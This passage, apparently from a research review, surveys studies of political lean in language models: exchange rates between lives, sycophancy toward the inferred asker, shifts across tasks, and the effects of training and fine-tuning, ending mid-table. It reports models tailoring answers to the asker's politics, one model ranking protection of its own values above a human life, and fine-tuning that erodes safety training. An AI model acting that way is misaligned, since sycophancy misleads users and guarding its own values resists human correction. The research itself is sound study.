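Here N is the number of lives, b is the utility of one life, and a is how quickly utility rises with N. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, although the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

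A large ratio can mean that a model strongly favours one group, or that it has a mild preference between groups and responds weakly to the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(gap in b / a). With a gap of 0.69, the rate is about ten to one when a = 0.3, but only 1.8 to one when a = 1.2.

The pseudonymous researcher Arctotherium (2025) ran the exchange-rate experiment on newer models and published the results in the online magazine Pirate Wires. In the first round, most models valued the lives of men, white people and US immigration officers below those of others, and only Grok valued everyone roughly equally. In a later round that compared people by political affiliation, most models valued environmentalists and socialists above capitalists, and Claude strongly preferred communists, according to the magazine's summary. Arctotherium argues that such preferences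 matter because almost everyone uses models in their default state, and gives the example of military analysts who consult a model without knowing whose lives it favours.

The political result fits the leftward lean found in other tests. But the experiment forces the model to choose, which affects its answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the main exchange-rate findings did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. Given that option, GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally, regardless of nationality.

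Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this. They found that a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter whichever order the options appear in, so averaging the two orders gives a 50–50 tie. Their method can therefore register indifference even though the prompt does not offer it. The two findings are compatible if GPT-4o has a slight tilt that decides forced choices but chooses equality when that answer is available.

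Which finding is more relevant depends on the agent's task. The foundation's agent has to fill a fixed number of places, so a tie for the last one forces a choice, much as the experiment does. But an agent that writes an assessment of each application can call two of them equally good.

Khan and colleagues also found that superficial changes to a question can substantially change a model's answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, survey questions from 15 countries, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Pairwise choices seem steadier than survey answers under such changes, but until 2026 robustness checks mostly didn't test the effect of changing the person asking or the task, both of which vary in ordinary use.

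### Who seems to be asking

If a model is sycophantic, its measured lean may come partly from what it infers about the person running the test. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) examined this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* by keeping the questions the same and changing only what the asker said about themselves.

The researchers used the 62 statements of the Political Compass, 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a survey that records how Democrats and Republicans answered. They first asked GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 every question with no introduction. They then repeated both quizzes and the 500 panel questions that most divided the parties under six conditions, collecting 30,990 responses in total.

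All six models leaned left on all three instruments when the prompt didn't introduce the person asking. In the main comparison, the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" instead. For each panel question, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to determine whether the model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

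| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) | Replies naming the Democrats' preferred option as the one the asker wanted (average) |
|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When askers introduced themselves as conservative, the share of Democratic-leaning answers fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. When askers introduced themselves as progressive, the share rose by only 10 to 17 points. Measured by distance, the conservative introduction had eight times the effect of the progressive one. When askers introduced themselves as university researchers auditing AI, the share changed by no more than 5 points in any model.

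The last column of the table comes from a follow-up test on the 30 most partisan questions. Before answering, the model had to name the option the asker wanted to hear. With no introduction, models named the Democrats' preferred option 75 per cent of the time and the Republicans' 11 per cent. When a separate prompt asked who was likely to be asking, 94 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or similar, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

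Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the standard test prompt already implies an asker who wants a left-leaning answer. Telling the model that the asker is progressive would then change little, because the model is already answering for someone similar. If they are right, part of the political lean that researchers have measured in models is sycophancy towards the researchers.

### How much a ceiling effect explains

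The lopsided result could also arise without any such inference, because a model that already sides with Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of questions has at most 30 points of room to move toward them and at least 70 to move away. The progressive introduction produced between a third and three-quarters of the largest shift possible in its direction, and the conservative one produced between just over a third and nearly nine-tenths. Measured this way, the two effects are much closer in size.

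The distance measure has a tighter limit. In the main experiment, each model gave only one answer per question and condition. Like the model that always answers "agree" in the rent-cap example, it therefore remained some distance from any group whose members disagree with one another. A model that already gives the typical Democratic answer cannot move closer to Democrats, however progressive the asker is. The eightfold ratio is also unstable because its denominator is close to zero. When the researchers averaged four runs, the progressive introduction had no average effect on the distance from Democrats, but the conservative introduction still had an effect.

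Törnberg and Schimmel themselves compare the ceiling with the possibility that training has made models resist conservative cues. The most left-leaning models moved most for a conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and least for a progressive one (−0.79). This counts against resistance, which should have made those models move least for a conservative asker. But a ceiling also predicts both correlations, so they can't show that the models took the default asker for a progressive. The comparison also covers only six models, and the baseline score enters both sides of each correlation, so a model that scored further left at baseline by chance would automatically show a larger shift to the right.

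The 75 per cent figure is more direct evidence about the default asker, but the models named the asker's preferred option and gave their own answer in the same reply, so one may have influenced the other. When models rated the default asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, close to the midpoint of 4. A model can evidently rate an asker as centrist and still name the Democratic option as the one that person wants.

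When an asker identifies as conservative, some of the shift in a model's answers may be role-play, since the model could read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. That misreading is less likely when the asker claims to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. This claim produced a smaller shift in the same direction, so sycophancy probably accounts for at least part of the effect.

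The most useful evidence on the baseline lean comes from a small supplementary experiment with three askers. They were an ordinary American, a retiree, and a student doing civics homework. On the 30 most partisan questions, the ordinary American moved the models' answers 0.035 away from Democrats, the retiree moved them 0.032 away, and the student moved them 0.008 closer. A conservative asker moved them 0.469 away. If the baseline lean were mostly deference to a left-leaning academic, replacing the academic with a retiree should have reduced it far more.

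The wording of the Political Compass does not explain the lean either. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements where agreeing is the right-wing answer and 20 where it is the left-wing answer. A model that tended to agree with the statements would therefore score right of centre, but all six models scored on the left.

Most of the baseline lean seems to be real when the model has no information about the asker's politics, but it is a poor guide to the answers a self-described conservative will receive.

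### The same choice in a different task

Context includes the task as well as the asker's identity. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task and left the asker unspecified. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models: two versions of Llama, a Qwen model, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. One line before the options stated the task, and another after them told the model to reason within it before choosing.

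The first experiment had models compare 15 countries on traits such as culture, "vibes" and life expectancy. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons. The superficial changes that earlier researchers had tested had less effect. Rewording the prompt made a significant difference in 10 per cent of comparisons, and changing the randomness setting did so in 5 per cent.

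The second experiment repeated the utility method of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and threats to the AI itself. The broad order hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks, and the changes were largest where there is least agreement on a right answer. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings.

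Exchange rates were less stable than rankings. Trhlik and colleagues define the rate as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. If one outcome has twice the utility of another in a news article and five times in a Reddit post, the rate differs by a factor of 2.5. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times.

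The 2.47 figure compares the two most extreme of the five settings. The average shift between two settings was smaller, at 1.55-fold for the median pair. Ratios of utilities become very large when the outcome in the denominator is worth almost nothing, which helps explain why some pairs shifted more than 20-fold. Because this ratio is defined differently from the number-of-lives rate in *Utility Engineering*, the result does not mean that GPT-4o's ten-to-one figure would change by a factor of 2.47.

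The study undermines the idea of a neutral setting. Rankings from the prompt with no task differed from the others more than those from any setting except Reddit, and that prompt shifted all five models towards richer countries relative to their own averages. The Center for AI Safety uses a similarly bare prompt for its dashboard of 2026 models, with a one-line system prompt and extended reasoning switched off. The Center varies the questions, such as whom a model trusts or whom it cares about, but not the task the model is doing.

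None of the 50 outcomes was a disputed policy or a party, so the experiment does not show how much a left–right lean would change between tasks. It also does not show why the choices changed. The models may have adjusted to what the different readers of a Reddit post and a school essay would expect, much as they did to a conservative asker. The two views are partly compatible, since a model can have a stable broad ordering of outcomes and still decide close cases differently in each task.

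### What a score tells a principal

The political difference in the foundation's shortlist comes from close decisions about the last two places. A questionnaire score is weak evidence about how the agent ranks applications, because it comes from a different setting. Most models associate a questionnaire with a researcher or pollster, while the agent works from a system prompt that names the foundation and has 200 applications to read and rank. The score is still some evidence, because the broad order of a model's preferences tends to carry over from one task to another.

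A model whose lean depends on context is not therefore neutral. If it leans left for progressive users and right for conservative ones, neither group gets a balanced answer, even if the average lean is zero. In delegated work, such a model adapts to the values it infers, which may differ from the principal's actual values. Suppose the foundation is named after a trade union leader, but its board wants merit to carry 70 per cent of the weight. If the agent infers from the name that need should carry 70 per cent, the board loses the same 2.5 points as it would with an agent that had a fixed preference for need. Withholding all information about the board does not solve the problem, since the models also leaned left with no introduction.

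Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that testers vary the asker's identity and report how much the answers change, as well as the baseline. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of real conversations instead of tests. They identified 3,307 values in Claude's responses and studied how these varied with context, though few principals have access to records on that scale. The foundation could run a smaller check with last year's applications and the agent's actual system prompt. If it changed only the description of the foundation and kept the scoring criteria the same, any consistent change in the last two places would show how much the agent's choices depend on whom it appears to be working for.

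## Where does a lean come from, and can fine-tuning change it?

A model's lean could come from the pretraining text it learned to predict, from the post-training that made it an assistant, or from a customer's later fine-tuning. The source matters because only the developer chooses the pretraining text and post-training examples, while any customer with a few dozen documents can fine-tune a model. Researchers have found evidence for all three sources. The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning, because outsiders can afford to repeat that stage and change only one thing.

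### The pretraining text

Most commercial developers keep their training text secret. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) therefore studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose pretraining text is public. They took large samples of each model's pretraining text and had two other language models label each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

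| Collection | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
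| Preference pairs (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political documents are a small share of all six training collections, but in each one the left-leaning documents outnumber the right-leaning ones. The post-training collections contain less political text than the pretraining ones, and it is more lopsided. The true imbalance may be larger, because when the models that labelled the documents were tested on news articles that people had already rated, they found 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones. A cruder count, based on the known leanings of news sites in the pretraining text, also found a left-leaning imbalance.

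The researchers then compared the collections with the models on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. They defined a collection's stance on an issue as

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. If 300 documents favour a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the stance is 200 ÷ 400 = +0.5. To get the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voting guides and collected 2,160 answers to each, across many wordings. The two sets of stances rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.88.

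A correlation across eight issues is weak evidence of a cause. The four pretraining collections also match one another so closely (0.96) that Falcon's answers would probably fit OLMo's text nearly as well as Falcon's own text. The timing is more informative, because OLMo 3's stances already had the same direction after pretraining alone, and later versions differed only in how strong their stances were.

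Pretraining can also influence the later stages of training. Developers often post-train with a reward model, which is a language model retrained to score answers as human raters would. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every word in the model's vocabulary. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way before any post-training.

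The gap could have come from differences in the raters' preferences, so the researchers trained their own reward models on top of Llama and Gemma with identical data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. Countering it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two at that point. Weighing achievement against relationships is not a left–right scale, but the result means that two developers could hire the same raters and still end up rewarding different values.

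### What post-training adds

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared 20 conversational models with six base models, meaning models that have only gone through pretraining. The study used four measures:

- how often a model used phrases that one US party favours in Congress
- the lean of its policy recommendations
- how warmly it described 290 public figures
- its scores on three political questionnaires

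The conversational models leaned left on all four measures. The base models leaned left much more mildly on the first three and scored near the centre on the questionnaires.

Base models often answer incoherently, which pulls their average lean towards zero, so post-training may only seem to multiply a small lean. Suppose a base model has a true lean of −0.4, but half of its answers are noise that averages out at 0. Its measured lean is then −0.2, and post-training that only taught it to answer the question would appear to double the lean. Rozado raises this possibility and leaves it open.

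Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, make a stronger case for post-training, though about a different bias. They gave the base and chat versions of seven small open models descriptions of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and made each model pick the country that had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and order. They kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the preference usually reversed when they asked which country had acted *less* justifiably.

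Post-training moved six of the seven companies' models in the direction associated with the company's home. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most. Its base version was close to neutral on China, at −0.15 in log-odds, where 0 means an even choice. Its chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

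Chance alone could plausibly produce six out of seven (p = 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. Even Qwen's preference weakened when it reasoned for a sentence or two before answering. Its log-odds fell to +0.84, and its actual choices split almost evenly. Bladon and Bent also cannot tell whether post-training created the preferences or made existing ones show up on a multiple-choice test. They think post-training more likely created Qwen's preference, because the base version answered in the required format almost every time and still showed no preference.

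These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ceron and colleagues measured views on domestic policy, and the large collections of web text they examined lean in much the same direction on those issues. Bladon and Bent measured attitudes to particular countries, and companies in Hangzhou and California might well train their models to answer differently about those. A model could get its views on welfare from pretraining and its view of China from post-training. The most likely explanation for left–right lean is that pretraining sets its direction and post-training makes it stronger, easier to measure, or both. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) fits this explanation. It compares the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concludes that post-training aligned the model only shallowly and left its partisan structure intact.

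Researchers need copies of one model saved after each training stage to tell whether a stage strengthened a lean or only made it easier to measure. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used such copies of OLMo 3.1 to trace a non-political preference for harmless options. The preference stayed flat while the model learned from example answers, then jumped when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. A sister model that went through the same stages never acquired the preference, but its pairs ranked the quality of reasoning instead of the assistant's conduct. What the pairs rewarded seems to have mattered more than the training method.

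Other biases may develop differently from political lean. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the stereotype scores of a small OLMo model hardly changed between stages of post-training.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Customers cannot rerun either of those stages, but they can fine-tune. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether fine-tuning on a small, respectable dataset about one subject changes a model's politics on others. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from the right, from the left and in a balanced way. For a question about what determines the best tax base, Claude argued in the right-leaning answer for taxing consumption, warning that taxes on capital distort investment. In the left-leaning answer, it argued for taxing capital gains and wealth, and stressed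 inequality.

All the answers are in dry academic prose, and the researchers instructed Claude to leave out parties, politicians and culture-war topics. The datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each version, with four passes through the data.

The original and fine-tuned models answered questions on ten political subjects and eight everyday ones. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The shift is the average score after fine-tuning minus the average before. On criminal justice, for example, the original model scored 0.65, and fine-tuning on right-leaning economics lowered that by 0.32, to about 0.33.

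| Subject of the test questions | Right-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Average of ten political subjects | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Control questions, such as whether jigsaws are relaxing | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

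Datasets closer to what a business might use had nearly as large an effect. Fine-tuning on 62 answers to finance questions, such as whether to issue bonds or borrow from a bank, shifted the model by −0.135 when the answers were market-oriented and +0.131 when they were progressive. Fifty answers about workplace policy shifted it by +0.152, about 90 per cent of the effect of left-leaning economics data on the same measure. These answers tended to attribute individual problems to structural causes and side with the affected employee. For instance, the answer about a full return to the office urged caution, saying such rules fall hardest on carers and disabled staff.

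General ability barely changed. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the original model got 94.6 per cent right, and every politically slanted version scored within one percentage point of that.

GPT-4.1 may not be a neutral judge of its own answers, so the researchers had three other models rescore them. The new scores showed almost the same pattern of shifts (correlations of 0.98 to 0.99), though the judges disagreed somewhat about the size of the shifts. In a test without a judge, the original model and its right-leaning and left-leaning versions chose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer to each of 159 questions. The original picked the left-coded answer 70 per cent of the time, the right-leaning version 42 per cent and the left-leaning version 86 per cent.

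The effect looks smaller on survey questions that pollsters wrote for people. The original model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 0.047, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics cut this difference to 0.008, and fine-tuning on left-leaning economics raised it to 0.072. The confidence intervals for the main results account for variation between test questions but not between training runs, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

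### Balanced data also moves the model

Fine-tuning on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 right on all ten political subjects, although it should have left the model where it was. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, where −10 is the far left, the original model scored −8.38, the right-leaning version −4.00 and the balanced version −3.50. Some of the rightward movement therefore did not come from right-wing content. GPT-4.1 starts on the left, and training on 200 academic answers of any kind may displace part of its usual way of responding.

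Comparing the two versions that answered the same questions from opposite sides gives a fairer measure of the slant's effect. The gap between them is 0.40 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is still large. A balanced version of the finance data moved the model by only −0.01, so everyday business text may be less of a problem than academic economics.

The replication on Gemma 3, a smaller open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, gave weaker results. Right-leaning economics shifted it by −0.039 and left-leaning economics by +0.087, a gap about a third as wide as GPT-4.1's. The workplace data shifted it by +0.046. Balanced economics shifted it by −0.060, further right than the right-leaning set did. On this measure, the Gemma results show that left-leaning data moves a model left, but not that right-leaning data moves it right any more than balanced data does. The forced-choice test supports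 the original claim better, because the right-leaning set reduced left-coded picks by 18 percentage points and the balanced set by 6.5.

Graham and colleagues discuss extreme answers at length, such as a model trained on right-leaning economics endorsing claims about race and IQ. On 85 prompts written to elicit hard-right views, that model's average extremity rose from 0.09 to 0.28, where 1 is fully extreme. But the balanced version also scored 0.28, and the right-leaning version's extremity also rose on hard-left prompts, from 0.11 to 0.31. Much of this increase looks like a general weakening of safety training, which earlier studies have found after many kinds of fine-tuning. The broad, milder shift in opposite directions is better evidence that the slant of the data matters.

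### Training compared with examples in the prompt

A customer can also put examples in the prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics answers and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on every topic. On new economics questions, this produced most of the effect of fine-tuning. With right-leaning answers, the effect was −0.21, compared with −0.26 for fine-tuning. With left-leaning answers, it was +0.17, compared with +0.24.

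On other subjects, five left-leaning examples usually moved the model left by 0.13 to 0.19, almost as much as fine-tuning did. Five right-leaning examples had almost no effect, with shifts between −0.08 and +0.07, and on criminal justice they moved the model slightly left.

The paper recommends few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview which direction fine-tuning will push a model. This would have worked for the left-leaning data, but a company with the right-leaning data would have seen almost no change in the preview and then a shift of −0.20 after training. Fine-tuning also used 200 examples, compared with five in the prompt, so some of the difference may come from the amount of data rather than the training itself.

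Diluting the data also affected the two shifts unevenly. When the researchers mixed in 200 ordinary answers about coding and everyday tasks, the leftward shift halved and the rightward one almost disappeared. Both results suggest that GPT-4.1 is easier to move further left than to move right. The balanced data makes this less certain, since it moved the model right even though it wasn't intended to.

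### Country music and Southern football

Fine-tuning can change a model's lean even when the training data doesn't mention policy. In another experiment, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about musical taste. One version was trained on answers that favoured country over hip-hop and called for children to hear "real songs with real instruments". On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting guide, the original model agreed most with the Greens (86 per cent), while this version agreed most with the AfD (89 per cent), the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag.

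Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tried something similar and got a different result. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 98 examples to name teams from coastal US states as its favourites, and another on 99 examples to name teams from the American South. Terry predicted that the coastal copy would become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative. Each copy then answered nine preregistered questions, rating its support for such things as gay marriage, gun rights and the two parties from 0 to 9.

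The answers changed considerably, but not as predicted. The two copies gave similar answers, and neither had a clear partisan lean. Both sets of answers became more supportive of gun rights and abortion. On a question about support for the US immigration enforcement agency, both copies often answered 0, while the original model had answered 5.

Terry suggests that the copies may simply have learned to voice opinions, since the original usually denied having any. They may also have become less coherent. The coastal copy once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection," when asked to explain a rating of 9 for abortion.

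The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Terry used another model, other training settings and only nine test questions. The content may also matter, because the sports answers were just team names, while the music answers often gave reasons. A complaint about filthy lyrics is better evidence of a person's politics than "Clemson football" is.

### Spread from one political topic to another

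The effects of fine-tuning on explicitly political data spread more predictably. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using left- and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. Fine-tuning a model on right-leaning answers about one topic also changed its stance on the other five.

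To find out why, they looked at neurons, the small units inside a network whose activity contributes to its output. For each of six topics, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of the same model and measured how differently each neuron behaved in the two. About 4 per cent of neurons showed a large difference on all six topics, and these were classed as general political neurons. Less than 1 per cent stood out only on particular topics.

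The researchers then copied neuron activity from a right-leaning model into the original while it generated answers. Copying the general neurons' activity moved the original's answers right on every topic, while copying that of the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on the matching topic. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the neurons' activity directly.

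Their method for limiting the spread, InhibitFT, freezes the general neurons during fine-tuning so that only the rest of the model can learn. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the average drift on the untrained topics from 0.63 to 0.42, or by about a third. The paper's figure of about 20 per cent is the fall in the score itself, not a proportion of the original drift. Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not help. Drift fell by almost half after training on crime, but by less than a tenth after training on science.

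### Why a narrow dataset might move everything

Political views are correlated. In pretraining text, for example, people who argue for lower taxes on capital are also more likely to argue for longer prison sentences, and a model that learns this pattern predicts text better. Fine-tuning the model on one view may then strengthen the views that usually accompany it.

Some invented numbers show how much a sign of a viewpoint can reveal. Suppose half of all writers are on the right and half on the left. Consumption taxes appeal to 80 per cent of the writers on the right and 20 per cent of those on the left, and longer sentences appeal to 70 and 30 per cent. With no other information, the chance that a writer wants longer sentences is 50 per cent. If the writer favours consumption taxes, the chance that this person is on the right rises to 80 per cent, and the chance of wanting longer sentences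 rises to

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

With three separate economic opinions, each as informative as the first, the probability that the writer is on the right would rise to 98.5 per cent, and the figure for sentences would rise to 69 per cent.

Sports teams would reveal much less. The first five of ninety-nine Southern teams are enough to identify a Southern fan. If 60 per cent of Southern fans are on the right, more teams cannot raise the estimate above 60 per cent, and the figure for longer sentences stops at 54 per cent. On this account, the size of a dataset matters less than whether its answers share anything besides a viewpoint.

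Fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights to make the example answers more likely, without carrying out this calculation. If one set of neurons affects many political topics, as Zhang and colleagues found, adjusting that set may be an easy way to fit the examples, and it would also shift the model's answers on the other topics. A related case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure computer code starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Graham and colleagues cite work which found that models learn the broad change there more easily than the narrow one. They lean towards a similar explanation for politics, in which the model picks up an identity from the data, but they leave the cause open.

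Some of their results fit this explanation badly. If the examples reveal a viewpoint, five right-leaning answers in a prompt should have had some effect on other subjects. The balanced answers also moved the model, although they reveal no viewpoint. The models trained on right-leaning economics chose right over left, clockwise over anticlockwise and starboard over port about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the original model, even though these choices have nothing to do with economics. Part of the effect may therefore come from loose associations with the word "right" rather than from a coherent set of beliefs.

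The main rival explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the tendencies a model learned in post-training. This accounts well for why fine-tuning on balanced data moved a left-leaning model towards the centre, but it cannot explain why fine-tuning on left-leaning economics moved the same model further left.

Researchers could test the bundle explanation by freezing the general political neurons and then fine-tuning the model on the workplace answers. If the model learned the policy but its views on crime did not change, fine-tuning on one topic probably shifts views on another through those neurons. A more demanding test would pretrain a small model on text in which views on tax and views on crime are unrelated. If the explanation is right, fine-tuning that model on right-leaning economics should not change its views on crime. Terry's experiment would also be worth repeating with fans who explain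 why they love their team.

### A company that checks only accuracy

Suppose a retailer wants a language model to answer its staff's questions about leave, working from home, appraisals and complaints. Its personnel department writes 50 example answers in the careful, sympathetic tone it uses with employees, and fine-tunes the model on them. Before launch, the company tests the model on 40 new questions about these policies, and it gets 38 right. The company also runs an arithmetic test and finds no change in the model's performance.

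Neither check could have revealed a political shift, because a lean shows up in questions without an agreed answer, and the checks included none. Two models could both get 38 out of 40 and still disagree about criminal justice, rent caps and whom to hire. If the retailer's answers resembled Graham and colleagues' workplace set, and its model behaved like GPT-4.1, its average score on political subjects would rise from about 0.58 to 0.73.

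This hardly matters for questions about annual leave. It matters more if the company reuses the model, already tuned to the firm and its tone, to rank applications to its community fund. Suppose the fund receives the asylum advice project and the apprenticeship scheme from the foundation's shortlist, and the original model would have given need 45 per cent of the weight. The apprenticeships would win by 7.2 to 6.8. If fine-tuning raised the weight on need to 55 per cent, the advice project would win by the same margin. Graham and colleagues measured answers to questions, not rankings, so we can't assume a change of that size. But the example shows that a small change could reverse the result, and the retailer's checks would miss it.

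The personnel policy may be exactly what the company wants, but its effect on the model's answers about other subjects is unintended, and nobody can predict that effect from the policy's wording. A handbook that stressed personal responsibility might push a model to the right, but Graham and colleagues tested only one workplace dataset, with no opposing or neutral version.

A better check would compare the model before and after fine-tuning on disputed subjects that the training data never mentions. The company could also train a second copy on the same 50 questions, but with bare answers such as "Staff may work from home two days a week." If only the first copy shifted, the explanations and tone would be the likely cause, and the company could rewrite them. If both shifted, rewriting would probably not help. As with the foundation, though, the most useful check is to rerun last year's applications,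 using both the original and the fine-tuned model.

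## Do personas and working conditions change an agent's politics?

Fine-tuning can change a model's political answers by changing its weights. Text in the prompt can change them too, but only while it stays there. Telling a model to be a Republican or a Marxist changes its answers a lot. In February 2026, a research lab reported that giving a model an unpleasant job can also shift its stated politics, though much less, even when nobody mentions politics.

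### Political roles assigned by a prompt

An early test with GPT-4o shows how far one sentence can shift a model's political answers. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) had the model rate six statements of Republican values and six of Democratic values, 100 times each, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). They then repeated the test after telling the model it was either a Republican who wanted fewer government services and a freer market, or a Democrat who wanted more services.

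| Assigned identity | Average for Republican statements | Average for Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | +2.43 |
| Republican | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | +2.84 |

The Republican identity reversed both averages, but support for Republican statements was lukewarm, falling just short of "slightly agree". The Democratic identity strengthened an existing lean. When the prompt contained only the party label or only the belief about government, the pattern was the same but much weaker.

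Dong and colleagues stress that an assigned identity lowered the model's agreement with the other side at least as much as it raised agreement with its own. When GPT-4o was assigned a Republican identity, for example, its agreement with Democratic statements fell by 2.97 points and its agreement with Republican ones rose by 2.43. But its agreement with Democratic statements had further to fall than its agreement with Republican ones had to rise. Both shifts covered about 54 per cent of the available distance, so the difference between them is weak evidence that the identity made the model especially hostile to the other side.

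To compare effects across different scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual answers:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages, and s is their pooled standard deviation. The Republican identity raised agreement with Republican statements by 2.43 points. The standard deviation of the answers was 1.67 without the identity and 2.02 with it, which gives a pooled value of about 1.85. So d is 2.43 ÷ 1.85 = 1.31. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

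### The persona that fails

An effect seen with a single prompt may come from its exact wording. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reduces that risk by testing each persona under 300 combinations of language, phrasing, answer format and other details. The study covers eight open models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3, in 14 languages. Each model responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass with no persona, as a centrist, and as a member of each of the four quadrants.

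Scores differed more between personas in larger models. On the economic axis, which runs from −10 to +10, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 by default, +6.94 when told to believe in laissez-faire and −7.42 when told to be a Marxist. The smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, stayed near the centre with every persona. Its answers pointed towards the assigned quadrant only half the time, as random answers would, so its central scores did not reflect moderation. Longer persona descriptions pushed the larger models further towards the extremes but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

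The next table gives the share of statements on which the largest model in each family moved in the assigned direction. The share expected by chance is 50 per cent.

| Persona | Gemma 3 27B, economic | Gemma 3 27B, social | Qwen 3 32B, economic | Qwen 3 32B, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
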